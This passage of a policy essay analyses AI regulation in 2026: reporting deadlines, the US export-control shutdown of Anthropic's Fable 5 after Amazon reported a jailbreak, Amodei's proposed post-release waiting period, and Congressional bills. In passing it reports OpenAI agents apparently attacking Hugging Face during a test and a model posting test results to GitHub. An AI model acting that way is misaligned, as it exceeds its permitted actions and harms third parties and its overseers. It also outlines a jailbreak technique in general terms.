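Several of these intervals are long compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 84 and 69 days, both shorter than a quarter. OpenAI moved even faster with Astra. If it had filed its California summaries on 1 July and 1 October, its warning that Astra might be Critical, its conclusion that Astra was Critical and the public rollout would all have fallen between the two reports. Counting from early December 2026, Illinois' first audits are about 13 months away. That is enough time for five more versions of Fable at the recent pace, or for time horizons to grow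 ninefold if they double every four months.

The incident deadlines are short enough, but they run from when the company notices the incident. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. If all of these rules had applied, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, before either date. A deadline would have mattered more when a model posted test results to GitHub, which OpenAI disclosed at least ten weeks later. But that episode hurt nobody and would not have met California's definition of an incident.

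### The US action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

California's law lets officials fine a company for failing to report, but it doesn't let them block a launch. The European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model under enforcement powers that began in August 2026. In June 2026, the Trump administration wanted to stop a release but had no law written for that purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls.

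Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary.

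The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use for AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

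Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on his letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An official told Axios in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second motive, the fear that China could obtain the model or copy it by training another model on its answers.

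Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws in the demonstration it reviewed. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

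The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. According to DW, he also cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks.

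Anthropic examined Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Thezvi had predicted this kind of side effect in *AI #173* while the models were offline, arguing that a model able to repair insecure code will inevitably reveal where the weaknesses are.

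On this evidence, Amazon's report about Fable 5 was probably a false alarm. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing includes no findings from that evaluation. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

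The government could have tested the sign before acting on it. Running Amazon's prompts through a few other models should take days at most, and acting first when a result is that close requires a strong case. With the invented costs from the earlier example of waiting for a test, the bar for provisional safeguards is 58% when the result is due in three days and 9.6% when it is due in three months. Fear of a permanent loss, such as China copying the model, would lower the bar. But that fear had little to do with the jailbreak, and it applied just as much after 30 June, when the government let Fable 5 return.

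Using export controls made the mistake more harmful. These controls depend on nationality, so Anthropic had to cut off American companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never meant for publicly accessible AI and was on "very shaky legal ground". In the longer term, the shutdown may also discourage companies from reporting weaknesses. Amazon had found a possible weakness and reported it, which safety policy should encourage, and the result was a shutdown at a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion.

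Anthropic has since proposed that developers score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, since other models could do the same. Such scores would give officials a reason they could explain in public for acting or not acting.

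### Rules that take effect without proof of danger

Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay asking for stronger government powers over AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the time, an executive order of 2 June only asked companies to volunteer access to a model up to 30 days before release.

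His November essay set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full summary:

- Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved outsider tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
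- Independent evaluators inside each company get access close to an employee's.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without the safeguards that level requires.

Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules in many areas, and companies to remain liable for damage their carelessness causes, even if they followed the rules.

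Unlike the other measures, the waiting period applies even if nobody has found anything dangerous. A late test result normally favours whoever wants to go ahead, but a compulsory wait removes that advantage. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose a company needs $T_0$ days to develop its next model with the help of its old one, and would need only $T_1$ days with the help of its new one. If it has to wait $W$ days before using the new one, and $W$ is less than $T_0$, it carries on with the old one and gets a fraction $W/T_0$ of the work done in the meantime. The wait then delays the next model by

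$$W\left(1-\frac{T_1}{T_0}\right).$$

The delay is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of time the new model would have saved. The table assumes that $T_0$ is 120 days.

| Days needed with the new model's help | Total with a 60-day wait | Total with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 105 | 112.5 |
| 60 | 90 | 105 |
| 30 | 75 | 97.5 |

A 60-day wait delays the next model by only 15 days if the new model saves a quarter of the time, but by 45 days if it saves three quarters. The rule therefore slows a company down most when AI is speeding up research most. An advantage is that no one has to measure the speed-up first, which METR and Anthropic found hard to do.

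People still have to use the time well. A 60-day wait would be long enough for a time-horizon measurement or an investigation like OpenAI's of Astra, but not for a laboratory trial with novices, which takes many months. Thezvi has a more basic doubt, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues, as METR does, that testing before release is not enough. It proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and require guarantees of safety before development begins. But nobody can yet predict what abilities a training run will produce, so a developer could rarely give such a guarantee honestly, and a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban.

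### Capture, China and enforcement

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that benefit itself. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge against the November essay. He argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep out competitors. He also objects that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

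The charge of regulatory capture fits the waiting period badly. The wait applies to much more capable models, so it burdens the leading developer most and doesn't burden a start-up that buys access to another company's model. Capture is a more realistic worry with testing and audits, because a large company can absorb their fixed costs more easily than a fast-growing challenger can.

Le Pogam's second point is harder to answer, because in June officials used a broad power without giving reasons. Anthropic replied at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A law setting up such a process could require the agency to publish its grounds and give the company a few days to respond, and could end each order automatically unless the agency renews it. These rules would have exposed the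 weakness of the Amazon report sooner, though they would not guarantee good judgement.

The objection about China is that American companies would wait and Chinese ones wouldn't. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that holds back technology will "leave the U.S. behind". In the worked example, a 60-day wait delays each generation by 15 to 45 days. A six-month lead would last 12 generations at 15 days each but only four at 45, and those four would take less than a year. The wait would therefore have little effect on the lead for now, but could shrink it very quickly just when AI starts to do most of the research.

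That calculation assumes that rivals gain nothing from American progress. If they partly catch up by copying American models, slowing American development slows them too. Still, a government that chose to wait would be wise to seek a similar commitment from China before the disadvantages of waiting grow.

Enforcement might be the weakest part of the proposal. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait, and any law would probably need a similar exemption. But some work, such as finding a bug in the training software, makes training both safer and faster. Inspectors would need records of what each model worked on, which is a good argument for placing evaluators inside the companies. The wait doesn't require proof of danger, but someone still has to measure capability in time to decide which models are enough of an advance to trigger it. A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series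 of small improvements, none large enough to count, unless the law measured each one against a fixed baseline.

### Bills in Congress

No American law imposes such a wait, though the November 2026 elections changed the politics of AI. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and they take control in January. President Trump still opposes measures that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for several ideas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

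The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar one.

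The FRONTIER Act, another bill with sponsors from both parties, deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The tech industry wants a single national standard instead.

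Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. Other ideas include continuous independent testing of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed which of these to put into a law or whether that law should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
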